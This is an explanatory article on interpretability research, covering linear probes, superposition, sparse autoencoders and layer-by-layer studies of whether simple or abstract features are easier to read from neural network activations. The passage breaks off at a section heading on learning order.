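# Are simple features easier to read from neural activations than abstract concepts, and what can interpretability methods recover?

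## What does it mean to read a feature from a network's activations?

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network's behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Its makers can therefore inspect every parameter and still not know what steps the network carries out. Much of the field instead studies the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing an input, and tries to infer from them what it has computed, for example that a photograph shows a lion or that a sentence is ungrammatical.

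Many researchers expect simple properties of the input to be easy to read from a network's activations, and abstract ones to form late in the computation and be harder to read. Some add that certain variables do not split into readable parts. The expectation is hard to test because "simple" and "easy to read" each have several meanings in the literature, and evidence about one combination of meanings often does not apply to another.

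### Activations and features

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of a list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each sum and passes on the resulting list. A common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The list that a layer produces for one input is the activation at that layer, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Language models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce one activation per token at every layer. Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), have activations of 512 and 1,024 numbers, respectively.

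Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares an activation to the memory of a running program, and a feature to a variable in that program. Someone reverse engineering a compiled program sees memory without variable names and has to work out which parts belong together and what each one represents.

In the broad sense, a feature is any property of the input, treated as a function that gives each input a value. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gives two examples for sentences: whether the sentence contains the word "cake", and whether it is grammatical. "Contains cake" is a surface feature because the form of the text determines it, while "is true" would be an abstract feature because true statements can take any wording. Olah finds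 the broad definition unsatisfying because it admits arbitrary mixtures, so "shows a car or a cat" counts as a feature just as much as "shows a car". But the definition is convenient because anyone who can label inputs with a property can test whether it can be read from the activations.

### The linear probe and the XOR example

The standard test is the linear probe. A researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a very small classifier to predict the label from them. The network itself stays frozen. For a yes-or-no feature the probe is

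p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w holds one weight per unit, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe answers "yes" when w · h + b is positive. For many classes at once, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use softmax(Wh + b), with one row of weights in W for each class. They liken probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The restriction to a weighted sum matters, because a more powerful classifier could carry out the interesting computation itself. (What even a good linear score proves is a separate dispute.)

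In a layer with two units, x and y, each either 0 or 1, a linear probe can read the feature "at least one of them is 1" from x + y − 0.5, which is positive exactly when the feature is present. It cannot read XOR, the feature "exactly one of them is 1". If s(x, y) is the probe's output, then s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) equals s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) for any choice of weights and constant. To read XOR, the probe would need both terms on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which would make the two sums unequal. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right.

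Now let the next layer keep x and y and add a third unit that computes xy. Ordinary network parts can do this, since for zeros and ones xy is the same as ReLU(x + y − 1). Fleuret, in *Linear separability and feature design*, uses the same construction to teach the problem: the four inputs become (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and a flat plane can separate the two kinds. The formula is

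XOR = x + y − 2xy

which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, as it should. It is a plain weighted sum of the three units, with weights 1, 1 and −2, so a linear probe reads it perfectly.

The third unit added no information about the input, since anyone who had x and y could have multiplied them. The same is true of layers in general. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Later layers can therefore lose information about the input but never add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to the same file printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but it wouldn't help a person decide whether to run from the lion.

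The theorem applies to a layer as a whole, but in a language model, one token's activation can gain information about other tokens because attention copies it from their positions. A probe that reads a single token may therefore improve with depth both because information has arrived from elsewhere in the text and because the network has converted it into a readable form.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the difference between having information and being able to use it into a quantity. Fix a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. The usable information that X gives about Y is

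I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the smallest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) that a predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest it can reach when it sees X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and computation cannot increase it. With a restricted V it can grow. Their example is an encrypted message, which holds everything the plain text holds and is worthless to a reader without the key; decryption creates usable information.

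If the four inputs are equally common, XOR has one bit of uncertainty. Given (x, y), the linear probe with the lowest average surprise assigns a probability of one half to each answer on every input, so the usable information is zero. A linear rule can get three cases right, but its confident mistake on the fourth raises its average surprise above that of the fifty-fifty probe. Given (x, y, xy), the usable information for a linear probe approaches one bit. An unrestricted predictor can already get one bit from (x, y).

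Real networks show the same kind of gain. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, Alain and Bengio found that the error of a linear probe predicting the class fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, and almost never rose along the way. Part of that fall comes from their method. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel over the whole image, so the probe received three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the last block.

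### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode their features as directions, which are fixed patterns of weights over the units of a layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each Wᵢ is a feature's direction and each xᵢ its current value. The features may be complicated functions of the input, such as XOR; only the step from feature values to activation is linear. The paper's main argument for expecting linear encoding is that every layer begins with weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly encoded feature in a single step. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The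 strong version already has counterexamples, while the weak one is hard to refute because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. The survey instead proposes stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs at a time.

A case they discuss shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which feature it is trained to read. Linear probes on a network trained on records of Othello games distinguished black discs from white with an accuracy of only 62–75%. Probes that classified discs as "mine" or "yours", from the standpoint of the player about to move, reached 99%. A disc's colour is the XOR of two statements, "it is mine" and "white is to move": the disc is black when exactly one of them is true. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

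A probe's weights are also distinct from the direction of the feature it reads, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose feature p has direction (1, 0) and feature q has direction (1, 1). The activation is then (p + q, q). Adding p to an activation moves it along (1, 0), but reading p requires the weights (1, −1), which subtract the second unit from the first to cancel q's contribution.

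That overlap becomes unavoidable in superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n. The features then interfere, because an active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were often active, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was rarely active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse a smaller case, in which one unit stores two yes-or-no features as h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both are on and cancel. If each is on independently 1%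 of the time, this nonlinear decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder accounts for 50% however rare the features are. A poor linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

Probes need labels, and so they find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a method for proposing features without any. It learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild every activation from a few of them. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder first computes how active each dictionary entry i is,

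fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

and a decoder then adds up the entries' directions dᵢ in those amounts, starting from a fixed offset d₀:

ĥ = d₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Training adjusts e, c and d to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises activity, so that most entries stay at zero on most inputs, and λ sets the balance between the two. The second term includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ. Each encoder row eᵢ plays the same role as a probe's weights, and each dᵢ is a direction. The earlier version by Cunningham and colleagues forced eᵢ and dᵢ to be the same, while Templeton and colleagues let them differ.

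Each entry in the dictionary is called a dictionary feature, and it may or may not match something the network uses. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature that was active almost only on apostrophes, and two more for apostrophes in other contexts, such as the one in "don't". Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original ones. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

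### What "simple" and "easy to read" can mean

"Simple" can mean close to the input, like the word "cake" in a text or a patch of green in an image.

It can also mean cheap to compute. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to output two features of a string of bits: a copy of one bit, and the parity of four others, that is, whether their sum is odd. Both are facts about the form of the input and neither calls for any interpretation, yet parity takes much more computation and the networks learned it much later. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measure this kind of simplicity with usable information. They take 10,000 features from near the end of a ResNet-50 and score the complexity of each as

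K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(layer ℓ → feature)

with the sum running over the n layers and linear probes as the family V. A feature that probes can read from the first layer on gets a low score, and one that becomes readable only at the end gets a high one. Detectors for colours such as grass and sky came out as simple, ears and structured objects as complex.

In a third use, "simple" means concrete, so the Golden Gate Bridge is a simpler concept than sarcasm. But a network needs a good deal of computation to recognise the bridge both in several languages and in photographs. Detecting an abstract property can take little computation when there is a surface clue, as when the single word "terrible" is enough to identify the sentiment of a review.

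"Easy to read" has a similar set of meanings, which the small network with units x, y and xy illustrates. In one sense, a feature is easy to read if it is decodable with labels, meaning that a probe trained on labelled examples predicts it well. By that standard, XOR is as easy to read as x, since a linear probe predicts both exactly.

A feature is strongly represented when it accounts for a large share of the variation in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues measure this share, which they call the variance explained, by using regression to predict the activations from the feature rather than the feature from the activations. If the four inputs are equally common, x accounts for 5/11 (about 45%) of the total variance of the three units, and XOR accounts for 1/11 (about 9%). Plotting the activations or comparing them by distance will therefore mostly show x and y.

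A feature is discoverable without labels if a method such as the sparse autoencoder finds it on its own. Suppose an autoencoder must reconstruct the four activations exactly, with the offset d₀ fixed at zero and the lowest possible activity penalty. It learns a dictionary of three directions, one for each nonzero activation, which stand for "x alone", "y alone" and "both". XOR is the sum of the first two, but neither XOR nor x has its own entry, even though x is one of the units.

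The question of whether simple features are easier to read has nine versions, and the answer depends on which pair of meanings is used. Some versions are nearly trivial. A feature close to the input will be decodable from early layers unless the network scrambles it, and in the experiment with bits a linear probe could read the copied bit from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. On the measure of Fel and colleagues, features that take little computation are decodable earlier by definition, because the measure counts early decodability. Whether these features are also more strongly represented is an empirical question, and Lampinen and colleagues found that they usually are, even when the network computes them and features that take more computation equally well. Whether concrete concepts are easier to discover without labels than abstract ones is also an empirical question, and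 a few examples cannot settle it. Templeton and colleagues found dictionary features for sarcasm as well as for the bridge, and some that responded both to code with a security flaw and to general discussion of security flaws.

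## Do abstract features appear only in deeper layers?

Much of the evidence that abstract features form late in a network comes from studies that train the same kind of probe on each layer and compare the scores. Belinkov and Glass (2019) surveyed this work for language and speech in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. In several studies, they see a hierarchy in which lower layers hold more information about local properties of the input and higher layers hold more about global or abstract ones, but they say the studies are too diverse to combine easily into a single picture. The studies they cite usually infer that a high layer holds an abstract feature because a simple classifier can predict the feature from that layer, and Belinkov and Glass do not claim that abstract features are unreadable.

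Later work supports the idea that features requiring more computation tend to become readable in deeper layers. But many abstract features are readable well before the last layers, and the best layer for reading a given feature varies between networks.

### Translation and speech networks

Belinkov and Glass illustrate the method with a machine translation study by Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), who trained one network to translate English into French and another to translate English into German. They ran each network's encoder, which processes the source sentence, on English text with grammatical annotations and trained logistic regression probes to predict the annotations from the activations. The probes could predict grammatical properties of both single words and whole sentences. The lower layer preserved local features, while "more global, abstract information" tended to be in the upper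 layer.

A feature can be global without being abstract, though. Sentence length is global because it depends on every word, but it is a surface feature. A finding about global features therefore doesn't necessarily apply to abstract ones.

The survey's example from speech is *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017), which studies a network that learned to match photographs with spoken descriptions. The network receives 13 numbers for each moment of sound. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring moments, and then five recurrent layers carry information forward in time. The output is an embedding, one list of numbers for the whole utterance, trained to lie close to the embedding of the matching photograph. The training data contain no labels for phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, such as /b/ and /m/ in "be"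 and "me".

One test used triples of syllables like "be", "me" and "my". "My" shares its consonant with "me" and nothing with "be", so a representation that captures phonemes should place "my" closer to "me" than to "be". Guessing would be 50% accurate. Across 34,288 triples, comparing distances between the raw inputs was 72% accurate. Accuracy was 73% at the convolutional layer, rose to 84% at the second recurrent layer, then fell to 75% at the fifth and 67% in the final embedding. Probes trained on labelled phonemes also did best at the first two recurrent layers.

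Belinkov and Glass summarise the result as lower layers encoding more phonological information. This is true of the recurrent layers, but phonemes are harder to read from the input and the convolutional layer, which lie below them. The /d/ in /di/ differs acoustically from the /d/ in /du/, and human listeners hear them as the same consonant only in context, so a network has to compute the category. Phonemes are more abstract than the sound signal but less abstract than the meaning of the sentence.

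Alishahi and colleagues also tested where the network discards information about the form of words. For each of 25 synonym pairs, they generated spoken sentences that differed only in which synonym they contained, then trained probes to identify the synonym. Error rates were low at every recurrent layer and relatively high only in the final embedding, so information about form remained almost to the end of the network, even as information about meaning grew.

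The depth at which phonemes are most readable varies between networks. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) trained another network to match images with speech, using recordings of people instead of synthetic voices. It had four recurrent layers of a different type. In most of their tests, phonemes were best encoded at recurrent layers 3 and 4, the top two. In a transformer (the attention-based design of current language models) that transcribes speech into text, phonemes were most readable shortly before the final layer. A transcription network needs phonemes close to its output because they largely determine the spelling, whereas a network that matches speech to images needs the meaning there.

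Chrupała and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights, a comparison missing from the earlier phoneme studies. Most scores on these networks were well above zero. When the probe received activations from a single moment of sound, untrained recurrent networks scored almost as well as trained ones, and the untrained networks' higher layers scored better than their lower ones. Recurrent connections mix neighbouring moments even when the weights are random, and this mixing can help a linear probe. A score that rises with depth therefore does not by itself show that the network has learned to build the feature. Scores differed much more clearly between trained and untrained networks when the probe received activations averaged over the whole utterance.

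### The order of linguistic tasks in BERT

Older language software often worked in stages. It labelled each word's part of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), then decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the same sequence in BERT, a language model that learns mainly by filling in missing words. They trained probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer version.

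They measured depth in two ways. In one, the probe receives a weighted average of all layers and learns the weights s₀, …, s₂₄ itself. The sum Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, which they call the centre of gravity, is then the average layer on which the probe relies. In the other, they train a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and record the gain Δ_ℓ in the score when layer ℓ becomes available. The expected layer is

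Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

with both sums running from layer 1 to layer 24. It leaves out whatever a probe can already predict from layer 0, where each token's activation doesn't yet depend on its context. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by the two kinds of parsing, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version of BERT showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

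Tenney and colleagues' results are more complicated than a simple sequence of stages. For many tasks, the largest gains in probe performance came in layers 1 to 7, because shallow clues are enough to guess many cases. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly the whole network. Individual sentences also departed from the average order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", a more abstract feature became readable before a simpler one was settled. The probes first labelled "Toronto" as a place, and switched to "organisation", meaning the sports team, only after its semantic role as the thing smoked had become readable.

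Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, argued that even the average order lacks conclusive support. They began with a related study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), who had placed surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Its ten tasks reached their best scores at these layers of the 12-layer model:

| Group | Task | Best layer |
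|---|---|---|
| Surface | Length of the sentence | 3 |
| Surface | Which of a set of words it contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 7 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject (singular or plural) | 6 |
| Semantic | Number of the object | 7 |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses are swapped | 9 |
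| Semantic | Whether a word has been replaced by an odd one | 12 |

Both surface tasks peak before all the others. The order between syntactic and semantic tasks is much weaker. Of the 15 pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in eight, earlier in three and at the same layer in four. Niu and colleagues summarise this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It is 0.596 for all three groups and 0.269 without the surface tasks. The location of a peak can also mean very little, because scores at different layers can be almost equal. For tense, layers 6 and 11 differ by at most 0.3 percentage points.

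Niu and colleagues object to Tenney and colleagues' use of averages. The expected layer follows the classical order closely (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity does not (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). An average can also mislead when the gains are spread out. A task that gains equally at all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, so it looks "deeper" than a task that gains only at layers 1 to 5, even though it gains at those layers too. For all eight tasks, the largest gain came within the first four layers, and for six of them it came at the first. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

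They then built a probe that learns which layers and words to rely on for each sentence, and trained it with 20 random seeds. The rank correlation was 0.503 across all three groups of tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The layers the probe relied on most changed from sentence to sentence and from seed to seed, but the words were much more stable. To read tense, for example, the probe relied on the verb at every layer.

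This re-analysis has weaknesses too. Eight tasks are few for a correlation, and researchers disagree about whether the weights a probe learns reliably indicate where information is. The grouping is also doubtful, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, because tense and subject number are arguably matters of grammar. Both papers support the claim that difficult cases need more layers on average, but neither finds that semantic information is absent from the early layers.

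### Language, tense, subjectivity and truth

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared layers in two more recent models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. They collected sentences for four questions: which of 20 languages a sentence is in, whether its tense is past, present or future, whether it expresses an opinion or a fact, and whether it is true. The true and false sentences came from an earlier study of truth probes.

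Unlike the usual kind, their probes learn to predict the model's own answers. The researchers first gave the model the sentence together with the question and recorded the probability of each possible answer. Then they ran the model on the sentence alone and trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the activation. A good score means that the activation already contains, in linear form, the answer the model would give if asked, whether or not that answer is correct.

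In Llama 3.1, probes for language and tense already scored high in early layers, while scores for subjectivity and truth increased with depth and peaked in the middle layers. This is consistent with abstract features taking longer to form, but not with their belonging to the deepest layers. The probes often matched the model's probabilities slightly less well towards the last layers, possibly because those layers prepare the prediction of the next token, for which the truth of the sentence may matter little.

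For subjectivity, the probe at a middle layer predicts how Llama 3.1 would answer the question, which is not the same as whether the sentence expresses an opinion. The probe matched the model's answers with an F1 of 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. But those answers agreed poorly with the human labels. Their F1 was 0.63, while always giving the most common answer would have reached 0.64. For truth, the model's answers were closer to the labels, with an F1 of 0.86.

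Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern across layers except on subjectivity, where its answers hardly varied. Valer and colleagues detect such cases with a collapse score,

C = 1 − H(average answer) + average H(answer)

where each answer is a list of probabilities and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model gives the same probabilities for every sentence, the two entropy terms are equal and C is 1. If it is always certain and uses all answers equally often, C is 0. Gemma 2 scored 0.91 on subjectivity. A probe can imitate nearly constant answers while ignoring the activation, so the result says almost nothing about where Gemma 2 represents subjectivity, or whether it does.

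At a middle layer, probes matched Gemma 2's answers about language with an F1 of only 0.62, compared with 0.98 for Llama 3.1. Valer and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma 2 was trained mostly on English. Gemma 2's scores for truth also changed considerably when the possible answers were "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" instead of "True" and "False", especially in the early layers, while Llama 3.1's hardly changed.

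The four labels also show that researchers use the word "surface" loosely. Valer and colleagues classify tense as a surface property, but it is one of the semantic tasks among the ten used for BERT. The language of a sentence is abstract in that countless different sentences are in French, but a few common words are usually enough to identify it. An early peak for language may therefore mean only that the feature takes little computation.

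### Measuring complexity in an image classifier

Fel and colleagues avoid such labels by measuring how much of the network's computation a feature needs. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier for 90 epochs (passes through the data), after which it classified 78.9% of test images correctly. They then learned a dictionary D of 10,000 feature directions from the penultimate layer, about five times as many as the layer has units. For each image x, they found the non-negative feature values z that bring zD closest to the layer's activation.

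Their score K, from the previous section, is 1 minus the usable information (V-information) that linear probes get about a feature, averaged over the layers. A high K means a complex feature. Suppose there are ten layers and the information runs from 0 to 1. A feature fully readable at every layer has K = 0, and one fully readable at the last layer but not at all before it has K = 0.9. The paper's explanation just below its formula for K mistakenly associates a higher score with a readily accessible feature, which is true of the average information but not of K. The rest of the paper treats high K as complex.

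K is calculated from an average, so it doesn't show how a feature develops across layers. K is 0.5 both for a feature that is half readable at all ten layers and for one that is unreadable at the first five layers and fully readable at the next five.

K also depends on how this particular network computes a feature. It equals the amount of computation the feature requires only if each layer makes the feature as easy for a linear probe to read as any computation of that depth could. A network can violate this assumption by storing an intermediate result in a form that a linear probe cannot use, such as holding x and y before computing their XOR, and K then overstates the feature's complexity. Fel and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a trained classifier, whose task is to make the classes linearly separable, but they acknowledge that it clearly fails early in training.

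The researchers grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. The simple features detected colours, lines, blurred backgrounds and the text of watermarks. Features of middling complexity detected low-quality images, trademarks and people, although the classifier has no category for people. Features for whiskers and insect legs were the most complex, and those for curves also scored high. Complexity in this sense has little to do with abstraction. A curve is an elementary shape and an insect leg is a concrete object, yet detecting either took more of the network's layers than detecting a watermark.

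The route of a feature through the network also depends on its complexity. Each block of a ResNet computes

f_{ℓ+1}(x) = f_ℓ(x) + g_ℓ(f_ℓ(x))

where f_ℓ(x) is the activation that enters the block. The block thus passes on its input unchanged and adds the result of a new computation g_ℓ. Fel and colleagues took the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features and measured how closely each of the two terms matched the final feature values. For the simple features, the unchanged term contained nearly all the information after the third block. They describe these features as "teleported" to the end of the network. The complex features took shape gradually, with contributions from both terms.

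Deep layers can thus contain simple features as well as complex ones, and a colour detector that forms near the input may be just as readable near the output. But the sample favours this result because all 10,000 features come from the penultimate layer. This excludes any feature that the network computes early and later discards, as the speech network largely did with the form of words.

Complex features also tended to appear later in training. For each feature in the finished network, Fel and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could predict it from the penultimate layer at every earlier epoch, then averaged the results into a score for how late it became available. The correlation between this score and K was close to 0.5, so many features depart from the trend.

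Finally, they compared complexity with importance. The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's units, so each feature contributes its value times a fixed weight. A feature's importance is the average size of that contribution. After one epoch, important features were not particularly simple. By the end of training, simple features had the most influence on the output and complex ones generally had less.

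The average complexity of all features rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while the most important 1% became simpler during training. Fel and colleagues compare this simplification to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. If they are right, the depth at which a feature forms depends partly on how much the network relies on it. But they extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the important features at the end may not be the same ones as at the beginning. Some of the drop in complexity could come from simple features replacing complex ones in the top 1%.

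### Single neurons in early and middle layers

The probes in all these studies used whole activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead restricted each probe to at most k neurons and varied k. With k = 1, the probe uses only the single neuron that best predicts a feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes used neurons inside each layer's feed-forward part, where a nonlinear function acts on every neuron separately.

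In the early layers they looked for 21 compound expressions such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The probe had to distinguish "social security" from "social" followed by anything else and from "security" preceded by anything else. For each expression they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. Over a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of the 20 texts that activated it most contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 texts would have badly misunderstood the neuron.

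The network can still tell the phrases apart by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each respond to hundreds of phrases but have only "social security" in common. When that phrase occurs, all three activate and their sum is large, while other phrases activate fewer of them. The scheme works well for word pairs because only one pair can end at each token, so two pairs never activate the neurons at the same time. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of the one-billion-parameter model whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word pairs they observed. They call this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

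They also have indirect evidence that this is common in early layers. In an idealised model of the scheme, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative constants, so that weak, accidental combinations of inputs don't activate them. In the Pythia models, this pairing of weights and constants was strongest in roughly the first quarter of the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seem to have only one role, which is to respond to a broader feature of the context. One responded to French text, another to code in the programming language Go, and a third to US patent documents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features are important enough to have a neuron each. The features may also be harder to superpose, because several can apply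 to the same text at once.

To test what the French neuron contributes, the researchers set it to zero throughout. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this increased the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing a single neuron increased the error by only 0.2%.

They emphasise how hard it is to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons do not activate inside comments. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no random sample contains it. Success with a probe that uses several neurons is also hard to interpret. If one neuron predicts "is an athlete" poorly and several predict it well, the network may be using superposition, or it may have a separate neuron for each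 sport.

In these results, the language of a whole text is easier to read from a single neuron than an exact word pair is, which reverses the common expectation. A linear probe on many neurons reads both easily. This difference also explains how language can be readable in the early layers of Llama 3.1 while the French neurons of the Pythia models lie mostly in the middle layers, because a whole activation can reveal the language in earlier layers than those where a single neuron is devoted to it.

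The number of neurons that represent a feature can also depend on the model's size. Larger Pythia models tended to represent programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons, while the number for parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest text properties, the smallest models used the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though that model distinguishes more kinds of capitals.

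## Does a network represent simple features more strongly than complex ones?

Lampinen and colleagues found that features requiring less computation usually account for more of the variance in a layer, even when the network has learned all the features. They also found several exceptions, and other properties besides complexity mattered.

Much of the earlier research on simplicity in neural networks was about which clue a network relies on when several predict the same label. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a compression problem, in which a complex feature is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the network. A feature that adds 1,000 bits to the network's description and saves 0.1 bits per training example is worth learning once there are more than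 10,000 examples. In this setting, the network can use one feature in place of another. Lampinen and colleagues instead gave each feature its own output, so the network had to compute all of them.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

Lampinen and colleagues calculate the variance explained by a feature as

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ(f)‖² / Σ‖h‖²

where h is an activation minus the layer's average, ĥ(f) is what a linear regression predicts for it from the feature's value f, and both sums run over a set of inputs. They fit the regression on one set and calculate R² on another, so the result can be negative if the regression fails to generalise.

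For a yes-or-no feature, the best prediction is the average activation of all inputs with the same answer. Apart from sampling error, this gives

R² = p(1 − p)‖m₁ − m₀‖² / V

where p is the share of inputs that have the feature, m₁ and m₀ are the average activations with and without it, and V is the total variance of the layer. A feature is strong in this sense if it moves the average activation a long way compared with everything else that varies.

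Suppose a layer has two units. One is 3 when feature A is present and −3 when it is absent, and the other is 1 or −1 depending on feature B. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, the units have variances of 9 and 1, so A accounts for 90% of the total variance and B for 10%. Yet a probe can read either feature perfectly from the sign of its unit. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both units would still leave the mean values for B five standard deviations from the boundary at zero.

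The sizes also don't determine how much each feature affects the output. If the next layer divides the first unit by 3 and leaves the second alone, A and B contribute equally. Another network could have both units at ±3 and divide both by 3. Its output would be the same, but A and B would each account for 50%. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes how this works in a two-layer linear network, y = W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activations without changing the output. In a ReLU network, one can still multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output.

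Networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in how strongly they represent each feature. If trained networks represent simple features more strongly, it must be because training tends to find networks that do so among the many that compute the same function.

### Copying a value and computing a parity

Lampinen and colleagues used a small network with four hidden layers for the task of outputting a copied value and the parity of four others. The input list had 32 entries according to the main text and 64 according to an appendix. Most of the entries were irrelevant to both outputs. In the main runs, the copied value appeared at four positions to match the four inputs of the parity. The gap between the two features was slightly smaller when the copied value appeared only once.

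In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured both features in the network's last hidden layer, which has 64 units. Each output is a weighted sum of those units, so at this point the network has finished the hard part of the parity computation and both features have the same role. The trained network gave the right answer for both on every test input, but the copied value explained over 50% of the variance in the layer and the parity only about 5%. Neither feature explained the rest. Since the network has only two outputs, at most two dimensions of the layer can affect its answers.

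The gap also appeared in single units. Most units responded to the copied value, while the network concentrated its encoding of the parity in fewer units. Even the units that carried information about the parity usually varied more with the copied value, so a researcher who labelled each unit with the feature that drives it most would rarely write "parity".

The network learned to copy the value almost immediately, but the variance explained by that value kept growing long afterwards. It grew fastest while the network was improving most at computing the parity. Learning the complex feature thus strengthened the simple one. In further experiments with four features at a time, adding complex features also strengthened the simple ones, but adding simple features weakened the complex ones.

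### The effect of learning order

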